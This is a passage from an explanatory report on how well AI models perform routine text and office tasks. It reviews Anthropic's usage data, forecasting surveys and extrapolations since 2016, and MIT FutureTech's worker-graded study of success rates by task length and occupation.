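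Self-grading could also miss different errors in different kinds of work. A model that gets a point of law wrong because it doesn't know the law may miss the mistake when it grades the answer, so the true gap between simple and expert tasks could be wider than four points. But the ratings may overstate success on simple office work too, because a transcript of a routine letter usually doesn't show that it went to a client who should never get a form letter. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in high success rates, although it published an overall rate of only 49% for the API.

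Selection also affects the Claude data. METR gives every model the same tasks, but people choose what to bring to Claude and tend to avoid tasks they expect it to fail. If office staff never give Claude tasks that depend on unwritten habits, those tasks cannot lower its success rate on simple work. The relation between schooling and success is also inconsistent. Countries where prompts require more schooling have lower success rates, but US states show the opposite pattern, which is no longer significant once the researchers control for other differences.

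Success rates differ about as much between newer and longer-standing users as between the simplest tasks and college-level ones. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed when the user had joined at least six months earlier. The advantage was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task and about 4 after further controls. Longer-standing users may have learned to give Claude better instructions, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

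Grades from people who do the jobs are better evidence than a model's grades of itself. The MIT study collected such grades, so its results by job family offer an independent check.

### Simple jobs and expert jobs side by side

Appel and colleagues also estimated how much of each occupation's working day Claude could complete successfully. They weighted its success rate on each task by how long the task takes and how often workers do it. Data entry workers ranked near the top, even though people had used Claude for only two of the occupation's nine tasks, because one of those two, reading and entering data from source documents, fills most of the day.

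Radiologists also ranked higher on this measure than a simple count of their tasks would suggest, because Claude had high success ratings on their two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and writing reports. Self-grading is especially doubtful here, and a high rating doesn't mean a hospital could safely use Claude instead of a radiologist. Still, the estimate raises both occupations for the same reason, even though they would be at opposite ends of a ranking by expertise.

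People tend to use Claude for tasks that require more schooling than average. The average task in the US economy requires an estimated 13.2 years of schooling, compared with 14.4 for the tasks that appear in records of Claude's use. For travel agents, those records include planning tours and calculating the cost of a trip, but not printing tickets or collecting payment. The missing tasks require less schooling, but they also require access to a ticketing or payment system, so a chat response alone can't complete them.

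Claude's own estimates also suggest that it speeds up more advanced work more. With its help, people do high-school-level tasks an estimated 9 times as fast and college-level tasks 12 times as fast. Expert work also tends to pay more, so firms may have a stronger reason to use AI for it, even if AI succeeds at it slightly less often. Firms could therefore adopt AI for some expert work first, regardless of which work AI does better.

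### Which tasks come next?

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, describes two broad ways to predict which tasks AI will master next. Forecasters can extrapolate from what AI does now, usually expecting it to spread to similar tasks. Or they can ask what makes a task intrinsically difficult, considering the computation the human brain uses, the available training data and the cost of telling a model whether it did well.

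Erdil thinks judging by likeness has a poor record. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best where programmers could specify a problem and easily measure success. Deep learning then produced models that do many tasks without anyone writing the rules. In the mid-2010s, when the leading systems mostly made predictions from labelled examples, economists began to call AI a "prediction machine", but models that generate text and images soon made that description too narrow. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do did not mention answering questions, reading comprehension or programming.

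The same habit can produce very low economic forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu took an estimate that LLMs could affect about 20% of US tasks, measured by wages, and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks. With cost savings of about 15% on each, output rises by less than 1% over ten years. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a somewhat better LLM, but thinks it leaves out most of what matters, which is the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

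For those tasks, Erdil starts from the brain, which shows that about 10^15 operations a second are enough to do anything a human mind can do. Over the roughly one billion seconds in a person's first 30 years, that adds up to 10^24 operations, which the largest training runs had already passed. For most tasks, developers also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but in many areas they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil therefore expects AI to reach human level first where it has the greatest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in learning method. He includes scientific reasoning here, because evolution has probably given people much better methods for seeing and moving than for doing science.

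Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do with minimal competence. Much clerical text work now meets that condition, since models already sort messages, draft reminders and summarise reports. Past improvement is therefore a sensible starting point for forecasting progress on these tasks.

Reasoning from difficulty is more useful for the clerical tasks that AI still does badly. The web is full of polite letters and answers to common questions, but has nothing about which of a firm's suppliers always promises delivery too early. Developers can easily train a model to copy records because a program can check each copy against the original form, but replies to complaints are harder to score. People also learn their colleagues' moods and habits from very few examples. AI should therefore become dependable first at copying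 and sorting, then at standard replies, and later at complaints. Work that relies on unwritten habits would come last, even where a school-leaver could do it after a month in the office.

The two methods give different answers for the executive assistant. An e-mail proposing a new meeting time looks like the e-mails AI already writes, so a forecaster who judges by similarity would expect AI to succeed soon. A forecaster who judges by difficulty would ask how AI would know which meeting can move. At a company like Anthropic, agents may be able to work that out from old Slack messages. In an office where people settle these things in person, AI has no record to read, and it may learn to answer most of a tax adviser's routine questions before it learns the assistant's job.

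## How quickly have models improved on short text tasks, and did forecasters foresee it?

People have forecast AI's progress on text tasks since at least 2016, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to check how accurate they were. Forecasts of scores on language and maths tests mostly turned out about right or too low. Forecasts of when AI would do a whole kind of work have a more mixed record, partly because it is often hard to tell whether they have come true.

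### What researchers expected in 2016

In 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, worked with three colleagues to survey machine learning researchers and received 352 responses. Part of the survey covered 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to answering factual questions. Each participant got a random subset of the questions (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build AI to do it in less than a year, even if the lab chose not to.

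Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the survey's main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The surveyed researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026. In February 2023, Levermore judged which of the survey's 32 tasks AI had publicly achieved. Six of the tasks are close to ordinary text work. The years below are the researchers' median estimates of when AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success.

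| Task | 10% | 50% | 90% | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | Yes |
| Telephone banking as well as humans | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | No |
| Translate as well as bilingual humans | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 | No |
| Get high marks for a high-school essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | No |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Yes |
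| Write good Python code | 2019 | 2026 | 2036 | Yes |

Telephone banking is live speech, so strictly speaking it isn't text-based work, but a bank's text chat involves many of the same difficulties.

The dates for translation and essays are earlier than those in the 2017 paper, probably because Levermore used the answers to only one form of the question. Grace's team also asked how likely each task was to be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years, which tends to produce later forecasts. Respondents said AI would have an even chance of being able to write a top-forty song in ten years, but gave only a 27.5% chance when asked how likely this was within ten years. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks were more likely than not to be feasible within ten years (by 2026), depending on the form of the question.

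The forecasts for three of the six tasks had not failed, because they were not yet due. Levermore allowed labs a year to build whatever was feasible, so he counted only forecasts for the first five and a half years. Researchers had given only one of the six tasks, answering factual questions, at least an even chance within that period, and AI had achieved it. AI surprised them by answering open-ended questions and writing Python code at least three years before the dates to which they had given even odds.

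Levermore also calculated a Brier score for the whole set, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the task was achieved, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, and they would have done worse if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later. The forecasts implied that AI would have achieved about nine of the tasks, and Levermore counted ten. Some of his judgments were uncertain, and he put the true number anywhere from 7 to 15.

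Researchers did less well on text. By the same method, their forecasts for the six tasks in the table score about 0.32, worse than answering 50% to everything, and most of that score comes from open-ended questions and Python. With so few tasks, a different verdict on either of those two would change the result a lot. Still, the result fits Levermore's impression that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

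The verdict on essays is the most likely to have changed since. In early 2023 a high-school teacher judged two history essays by ChatGPT below average, at nine out of twenty or lower, and a university essay on social policy got a passing mark of 53. GPT-4 came out in March, the month after Levermore's check. Anyone repeating the check today would very probably count essays as achieved. It seems likely that a model reached that standard between 2023 and 2026, in which case both the earlier and the later date for essays were good forecasts.

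The two other tasks, telephone banking and translation, show that work can be automated before AI does it as well as people. In 2017 Grace wrote that people were already being replaced in both, yet five years later Levermore judged that AI still could not do either as well as people. A bank may automate calls long before AI handles them as well as its staff, if the system is cheap enough and customers tolerate it.

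### Extending the curve from GPT-3

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to calculate an answer rather than survey opinions. He used OpenAI's newly published test results for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, to estimate how much larger a model would have to be to score near the maximum.

The obvious method, plotting scores against model size and extending the line, would have led him to underestimate the benefit of size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That was far more text than the small models needed, so they scored higher than they would have with the amount of training suited to their size.

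He instead plotted scores against loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model about the size of GPT-2 had a loss of 2.2, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in nine. His key assumption was that two models with equal loss will do equally well on other language tasks, even if one is small with a lot of training and the other is large with less.

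The tests fell into eleven categories, including translation, reading comprehension, factual questions and common sense. To compare them, he rescaled each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and the best possible result as 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

On a test with four options per question, for example, chance is 25%. If the maximum is 95%, a model that gets 60% right has a rescaled score of 0.5. Finnveden set the maximum about 5% above human performance where researchers had measured it, and more or less guessed the maximum for translation.

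Next he fitted curves to the rescaled scores. Most categories had improved at similar rates and in fairly straight lines against the logarithm of the loss. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, he also fitted S-shaped curves, on which the log-odds of the rescaled score change linearly with the logarithm of the loss. On such a curve, going from 90% to nearly 99% takes the same proportional reduction in loss as going from 50% to 90%. He preferred the S-curves as a central guess, though he thought they were more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%.

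The last step was to convert loss into money. OpenAI's researchers had found scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training text. Finnveden used these to work out the size N and the number of tokens D needed for a given loss. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and in his version D grows in proportion to N^0.74. A hundred times more computation is therefore enough to train a model about 14 times larger on about seven times more text. He assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10^17 operations at 2020 prices.

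By this reckoning, scores close to the maximum would require at least a thousandfold increase in computation, costing about $1 billion. He thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He lowered that estimate to $10–100 billion to account for better software, partly offset by a possible shortage of good text. He expected cheaper hardware to reduce it to $1–10 billion within five to ten years. He never named a year, but the figures suggest the second half of the 2020s.

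Scores for arithmetic and for unscrambling the letters of a word barely moved among the smaller models, then rose quickly among larger ones. Finnveden thought this happened because the tasks are narrow, so a model that learns the trick gets nearly everything right. One commenter attributed it to tokens. A model receives a number or a word as a few chunks rather than as individual digits or letters, so it has to learn what each chunk contains before it can do an otherwise easy task. If either explanation is right, forecasters should expect occasional sudden gains on single tasks, even if the average across many tasks rises steadily.

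### From scores to jobs

Finnveden did not consider a high score on any one of these tests impressive, since models often rely on statistical shortcuts. But he expected that if a single model scored near the maximum on nearly all of them, with at most a hundred examples of each task, people could quite easily adapt it to automate many specific jobs, including three groups that Cotra had listed as short tasks.

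- Customer service and telemarketing, where each exchange is brief.
- Personal assistant work, such as scheduling, booking restaurants for meetings, sending routine e-mails and making medical appointments.
- Research assistant work, such as copy-editing, finding citations, summarising papers and writing routine code.

This list is very close to the work discussed here. He reasoned that some tests measure skills these jobs require. An assistant has to interpret ambiguous requests, remember the answers to many questions, and search a document for a fact and notice when it is missing, so that a human can take over. None of the tests measured programming, which he assumed was about as hard as other language tasks because GPT-3 already did it surprisingly well.

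He cautioned that running a very large model might cost too much for small, menial jobs. At one cent a word, a model costs about as much as a person who earns $10 an hour and reads or writes 15 words a minute. He also thought that introducing the systems could take years after they became possible, and that they would probably not be enough to automate most human economic activity.

Two updates tested the curves. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added the results of PaLM, a Google model about three times the size of GPT-3. Its average was almost exactly on the S-curve he had drawn from GPT-3's results alone. PaLM beat the predictions on SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, matched them on reading and common sense, and fell short on factual questions and filling in missing words. Finnveden did not draw strong conclusions from the average, because he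 had weighted the categories arbitrarily. He also pointed out that two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above a curve based on 2020 methods, so it was probably a little below the trend after accounting for those improvements.

By then researchers at DeepMind, another Google lab, had found that training smaller models on more text than OpenAI's scaling laws recommended gave better results for the same amount of computation. When Finnveden redrew his graphs in 2023 using DeepMind's scaling laws, they predicted faster progress even before he added any models. He then added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, though OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of his more than twenty tests. GPT-4 beat the prediction on school science questions, matched it on everyday common sense, and fell short on working out what a pronoun refers to and on reading comprehension with arithmetic. Its average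 was again on the curve, though he would have expected a newer model to do slightly better.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. At Finnveden's 2020 prices, that would cost about $80 million, a twelfth of his lowest estimate for reaching near-maximum scores. GPT-4 was already close to the top on several of these tests, but the remaining improvement was going to be expensive. A commenter on the 2023 update read the graph as showing that an average score of 90% would take about ten times more computation, and 95% about a thousand times more.

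The curves predicted test scores well, at least through 2023, but test scores have been a less reliable guide to whether AI can do a job. By March 2025, models were scoring near the maximum on many of the old tests, but METR still considered AI unreliable at assistant work.

### When "human level" measures the humans

A natural language processing researcher who replied to the 2020 post had given a reason to expect this. On many language tests, the people who write the answer key disagree with one another. They work from brief guidelines in an artificial setting, with no business reason to prefer one reading of an ambiguous sentence to another. Past a certain score, which the researcher called a noise ceiling, a model can improve only by getting better at guessing which reading an annotator chose.

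Suppose two careful people each sort 1,000 messages by subject, and 200 of the messages could reasonably go under either of two headings. If they choose between those headings at random, they will agree on all 800 clear messages and about 100 of the others. With one person's choices as the answer key, the other scores about 90%, which becomes "human level" on this test. A model that sorts the clear messages correctly and picks at random for the rest also scores about 90%. A clerk who knows that any message mentioning a refund goes to accounts could sort all 200 correctly but would still score about 90%, because the answer key is random for those messages.

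SuperGLUE was the researcher's main example. A model called T5 had already reached roughly human level on it after training on the specific tasks, but this had no great economic effect. In the researcher's view, if a model and people score equally on such a test, the people were unreliable, and an employer who cared about the result wouldn't trust either of them. People become reliable at work because they understand the rules and know what is at stake, and those conditions are very hard to reproduce in a test question.

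The researcher also had practical doubts. A customer service system must take the right actions in the firm's software as well as send the right words, and one wrong action can lead to others. Many uses might therefore need near-perfect accuracy, where extrapolated curves are least reliable. For other uses, models might already be accurate enough, in which case the obstacle was accountability or missing software, and better scores would make little difference.

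Finnveden agreed that beating people on every conceivable question would be much harder, but thought it was the wrong target. Humans and machines have different weaknesses, so by the time AI is better at everything, it will be vastly better at most things. In chess, for example, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but teams of a human and a computer kept doing better than computers alone. Anyone who waited for computers to win in every situation before saying they had overtaken people would have been at least 20 years late.

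He thought an error rate between 0.1% and 1% would be low enough for all the jobs on his list. Many of the tests deliberately included hard or ambiguous questions, so he guessed that a score of 90% on most of them would correspond to at least 99% accuracy in ordinary exchanges. He expected connecting a model to other software to be annoying engineering work that would take less than a year once the model could handle ambiguous language.

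The researcher replied that simple multiple-choice questions without context are weak evidence of reliability in a real workplace, and gave news reporting as an example. Writing an article that looks right is a small part of the job. A reporter also decides what is newsworthy, chooses whom to call, agrees with sources on how to use what they say, and answers for the result. Much of the difficulty of automating such work lies in turning it into a test with inputs and outputs, so any job that someone has turned into a good test may already be half automated.

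Finnveden was right about chess, and his point applies to forecasts about most tasks rather than all. But converting 90% on tests to 99% at work looks far too generous. In the MIT study, workers found only 60% of outputs usable without edits, even though the models were much better than anything available in 2020. The comparison is loose, because the study's tasks are longer and more varied than an ordinary customer enquiry, but 60% is still far below 99%.

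### The 2021 forecasting contest

Finnveden's curves came from one person's method. The best-documented trial of a group of forecasters began in August 2021, when the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score AI would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave full probability distributions and competed for $5,000 in prizes per test.

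One of the four, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school, college and professional exams. Experts would get about 90% of them right. Another, MATH, is a set of hard math problems. The other two test computer vision. The figures below are for June 2022.

| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
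| Recognising actions in videos | – | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the model | – | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MMLU and MATH results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MMLU, the log-odds of a correct answer rose almost twice as much as the forecasters had predicted. On MATH, they had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast startlingly high. On the fourth test, which measures how well a model resists deliberate attempts to mislead it, AI fell short of the forecast.

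Several circumstances partly excuse the forecasters' errors. With 60 to 70 participants, the prize money came to about $80 per person per test, which is not much for careful work. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, and one participant thought a wider range might have covered the MMLU result. The MATH record appeared on the day the forecasts fell due, so the forecasts would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier.

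None of this explains how far off the forecasts for MATH were. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, around $2,500 for a prediction about 2026, without Hypermind's limits. AI's score in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. When the contest opened, researchers had tried very few models on MATH, and one commenter suggested looking at how scores on other new tests had risen after publication. On LAMBADA, where a model supplies the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew that might still have guessed too low, but would have allowed for a jump.

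Forecasts for the second year were more accurate. In July 2022, after seeing how wrong the first forecasts were, Steinhardt made his own for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the MATH score, which was 69.6% (the 41st percentile of his distribution), and underestimated the MMLU score, which was 86.4% (the 66th percentile). In about two years, the best MMLU score had risen from 44% to just below the expert level.

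MMLU tests published knowledge, much of it specialist, so the result is better evidence of how models would do on a lawyer's exam than on a clerk's routine work. It is useful here mainly as a warning about forecasters, who seem to have taken low scores on both tests of knowledge and reasoning as a sign that progress would be slow.

### How the surveys have moved since

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The most discussed question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The years below are those by which the researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving. They come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

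| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Such machines could also do surgery and all office work, so these dates provide little direct evidence of when AI could handle routine letters, but they do show how researchers reacted to what they saw. The date moved two years earlier in the six years to 2022, then twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the public first used ChatGPT and GPT-4. If researchers had foreseen progress correctly on average, new evidence should have made the date later about as often as earlier. All three changes made it earlier, which suggests that researchers repeatedly underestimated progress, though three changes are few and the respondents were different each time.

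In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecasts gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model without help. Both tasks are specialist work. Researchers in late 2023 therefore expected AI to be able to do parts of a programmer's job within five years, though many thought it was decades away from doing the full range of human work.

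Researchers completed the latest survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. It went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers also predate GPT-5 and every later model, so it would be a mistake to quote 2042 as what researchers think now.

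The wording of the questions matters even more in the 2024 survey than in 2016. The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that AI could automate every occupation by 2098, 56 years after their even-chance date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It is hard to see what an occupation involves, beyond its tasks, that would take another half century to automate. The survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large, but think differences in definition and wording explain part of it. The narrow questions from 2016, though vague, are more useful for forecasting office work because people can eventually check the answers.

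### Ngo's ten-minute tasks

In 2023, Ngo predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. His prediction is close to the question here, and its deadline has passed.

Taken literally, this forecast was wrong. "Any" task includes work done by clicking through windows, where METR found much shorter time horizons than in software. If the ratio METR found between the two applied to GPT-5, its horizon for such work was two to five minutes, so it would have failed at more than half of the ten-minute tasks. The gap may have narrowed by the end of the year, but hardly by enough for AI to beat every human at every such task.

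Ngo's prediction also fails on a looser reading that counts only tasks whose inputs and outputs are text. By Claude's own grading, it succeeded at only about 60% of firms' tasks that take under an hour. Its success rate on ten-minute tasks may be somewhat higher, but it would have to be much higher to fit Ngo's wording, and an assistant who knows the office would still be better than the AI at rescheduling a meeting.

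Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated how fast scores would rise on a fixed set of questions, while Ngo overestimated how soon AI would cover everything in a very broad class of work. One prediction is not much to generalise from, but the two errors are compatible. A model can improve very quickly on average and still fail at a few kinds of task for years, and Ngo's wording allowed no exceptions. A prediction that AI would match an average worker at most self-contained text tasks would have been much closer. Workers in the MIT study judged about half of the outputs to be at least as good as an average worker's.

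## What do experienced workers find when they grade AI on text tasks from their own jobs?

About half of AI's answers match an average worker's, according to MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of AI. Its researchers asked people to grade AI's answers to text tasks from occupations they had experience in. In the July 2026 version of the study, Mertens and colleagues report 60,845 grades for 41 models, on 12,078 examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. They know of no broader test of AI on realistic work.

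### From a task list to graded answers

O*NET describes each task in a single line, such as "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes", which is too vague for anyone to attempt. The researchers used GPT-4 to screen out tasks on which a chatbot would save little time, then had GPT-5 turn each remaining line into six concrete examples of up to about 150 words each. In one restaurant example, the till has broken and a table of five wants three separate bills. The prompt lists the prices, the tax rates for food and alcohol, a half-price offer on starters and who shares what. The grader thought a person would need five minutes.

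GPT-5 also checked that a model could answer each example in text alone, that the prompt held all the necessary information, and that the example covered a meaningful part of the original task. It rewrote examples that failed, up to ten times. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 could not produce enough valid examples.

Five of the 41 models then answered each example. The models date from June 2023 to August 2025 and range from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All ran on default settings with the same instructions, including a 700-word limit.

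The researchers recruited graders through Prolific, an online platform for paid survey participants. Graders had to live in the US and have at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader picked a familiar task and confirmed that the example was realistic and representative, or else got a new example. Graders then read the five answers, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long a person would need for the task. They then scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks, implausible times and repetitive scores.

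A score of 1 to 3 means the answer needs substantial or complete rework, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after edits. The manager could use an answer that scores 7 or higher as it stands.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Needs edits or rework | 40.0% |
| 7 | Usable as is, minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable as is, average worker's quality | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable as is, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

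The study's headline rates of 27%, 49.7% and 60% are running totals, added up from the bottom of this table. In *Rising Tides*, a blogger who studied an earlier version with the help of chatbots objects that the headline claims rely too much on the lowest bar. About five in six of the accepted answers were also at least as good as an average worker's, so raising the bar to average quality lowers the success rate by only ten points, which mostly answers the objection. The blogger makes a stronger related point that if someone has to check every answer anyway, much of the saved time disappears.

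One of the weaker answers to the restaurant task shows that a small error can make an answer fail. Two groups shared a $12 plate of calamari, which the offer reduced to $6, so each owed $3. The model charged each group $6, which made one bill $63.08 instead of $59.84. The rest of that bill was correct, but a manager could not give it to a customer.

The 60% is hard to interpret because the graders scored no human answers. Nobody knows how often a manager would accept a colleague's first draft of the same work without edits. The best models in the study would already be close to people who passed 75% of the time, but far behind people who passed 95% of the time.

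### Success rates by date and by occupation

The 60% is an average over all 41 models, including some that were small or outdated when the survey began. The researchers also fitted a trend to only the best models of each quarter, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in spring 2024 and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in summer 2025. The rates below are for the minimally sufficient bar and are calculated from that trend's coefficients.

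| Time a person needs | Best models, spring 2024 | Best models, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 69% | 79% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 72% |
| 1.5 hours | 60% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 54% | 67% |
| 24 hours | 51% | 63% |

For a given task length, AI's success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and its failure rate was on course to halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Even on five-minute tasks, the best models of summer 2025 failed about one time in five.

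Success also varied by occupation. The table shows 13 of the study's 22 job families, with all models pooled. The last column is the success-length slope, the change in log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | None clear |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours | None clear |
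| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | None clear |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Sales | 62.6% | 4.8 hours | −0.18 |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
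| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | None clear |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 68.0% | 4.5 hours | None clear |

Repair work ranks highest because the study includes only the part of it that a model can do in writing.

These grades support the usual assumption that AI does worse on expert work, and they do so more clearly than Claude's grades of its own work did. The success rate for office work is 8 points higher than for computing and 14 points higher than for law. Task length accounts for more than half of the gap with computing, since the study's overall slope implies a success rate of about 59% for office tasks if they took as long as the computing tasks. Length explains only about a quarter of the gap with law. Lawyers may be stricter graders, and the legal result is based on only 600 grades. Healthcare professionals don't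 fit the pattern, since they train for years but accepted AI's answers slightly more often than office staff did.

The 63.9% for office work also includes the older models. If models improved as much on office tasks as on the average task, the best models of summer 2025 would have passed about 73% of office tasks.

Most press reports describe the preliminary version of March 2026, for which Mertens and colleagues had about 17,000 grades on roughly 3,000 tasks. In that version, success on three- to four-hour tasks rose from about 50% to 65%, while the July coefficients give 57% and 69%. The March slope was −0.31, with a doubling time of 3.8 months. The March version projected 80–95% success by 2029, the figure in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), and the July version projects 88–97% by 2030. Neither version measured employment, though Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*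 (2026) said the research showed that AI would not replace workers en masse.

### How much harder is a longer task?

Mertens and colleagues use the same type of curve as METR:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ T))

Here p is the chance that a grader accepts the answer and T is the time a person needs for the task, in minutes. For all models together, a is 1.02 and the slope b is −0.27. If models succeed at 60% of tasks of a certain length, the log-odds of success are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. For tasks ten times as long, the log-odds fall by 0.27 to 0.135, so the success rate drops 6.6 percentage points to 53.4%. In office work, where the slope is −0.14, it drops only about 3.5 points.

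When the researchers refitted METR's results, they got a slope of −1.08, which means the same tenfold increase would reduce success from 60% to about 34%. METR's curve for any one model is probably steeper still, because its 80% horizons are about a fifth of its 50% horizons, which implies a slope of around −2. The −1.08 may come from fitting a single curve to weak and strong models together, which would flatten it.

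Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's tasks include some that take a few seconds, which models almost always complete, but METR's slope was still −0.99 without the shortest tasks. Mixing models of different strength could have flattened the MIT curve, but the curves for individual models were generally no steeper. Errors in the graders' time estimates would also flatten the curve, because they put tasks at the wrong length. In a simulation, however, the typical estimate had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27, which the researchers find implausible.

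They think the nature of the tasks matters more. Like Ord, they treat a task as a chain of dependent steps, where one fatal mistake ruins the whole task. The slope is therefore steep if longer tasks have much longer chains. This is often true of programming, where one bug can make the whole program fail its test. In a long report, by contrast, a weak paragraph on page two does little harm to page three. The slopes by job family fit this explanation only loosely. Engineering and computing have some of the steepest slopes, but personal care and service has the steepest.

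This explanation is plausible, but the design probably also made long tasks too easy. In one example, which the grader estimated would take a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month programme for future managers at a factory with two sites, three shifts and a union. A person might spend most of that week talking to supervisors and union representatives. The model only had to describe a programme in 700 words, in one go. The researchers argue that the word limit would hurt AI most on long tasks and so make the slope steeper, and they point out that 84% of answers stayed below 600 words anyway. Their argument holds if graders wanted more detail, but if a good outline satisfied them, the limit let the models skip the part of a long task where they tend to lose track.

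A single short answer can't be the whole explanation, though. Each of Anthropic's records of firms' use of Claude also consists of one prompt and one response, but success was about 15 points lower on tasks of five hours or more than on tasks under an hour, by Claude's own grading.

Careless grading would also flatten the curve, because some grades would have nothing to do with the answer. Carelessness alone would have to affect about three-quarters of all grades to turn a slope of −1.08 into −0.27. Graders who failed one attention check produced almost the same slope as those who failed none (−0.272 and −0.267), though their grades showed slower improvement from older to newer models. Carelessness therefore seems to have obscured AI's progress more than it obscured the effect of length.

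The simulation tested only errors in time estimates, but the real survey also had noisy grades and shortened versions of long tasks. All three flatten the slope, so the true slope for office work is probably somewhat steeper than the study's, though it would be surprising if it came near METR's.

### Why a 2.7-month doubling time is misleading

According to the study, the length of task that the best models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with around four months in METR's work on software tasks. The study's doubling time is short mostly because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so it doesn't show that AI is improving faster at ordinary work than at software.

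For the best models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.411 a year and fell by 0.308 with each tenfold increase in task length. A year of progress therefore offsets an increase in length of 10^(0.411/0.308), or about 22 times, so the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. For tasks of a fixed length, the same year of progress raises a 60% success rate to 69%. If the log-odds fell by 1.08 with each tenfold increase in length instead, the doubling time would be nine and a half months.

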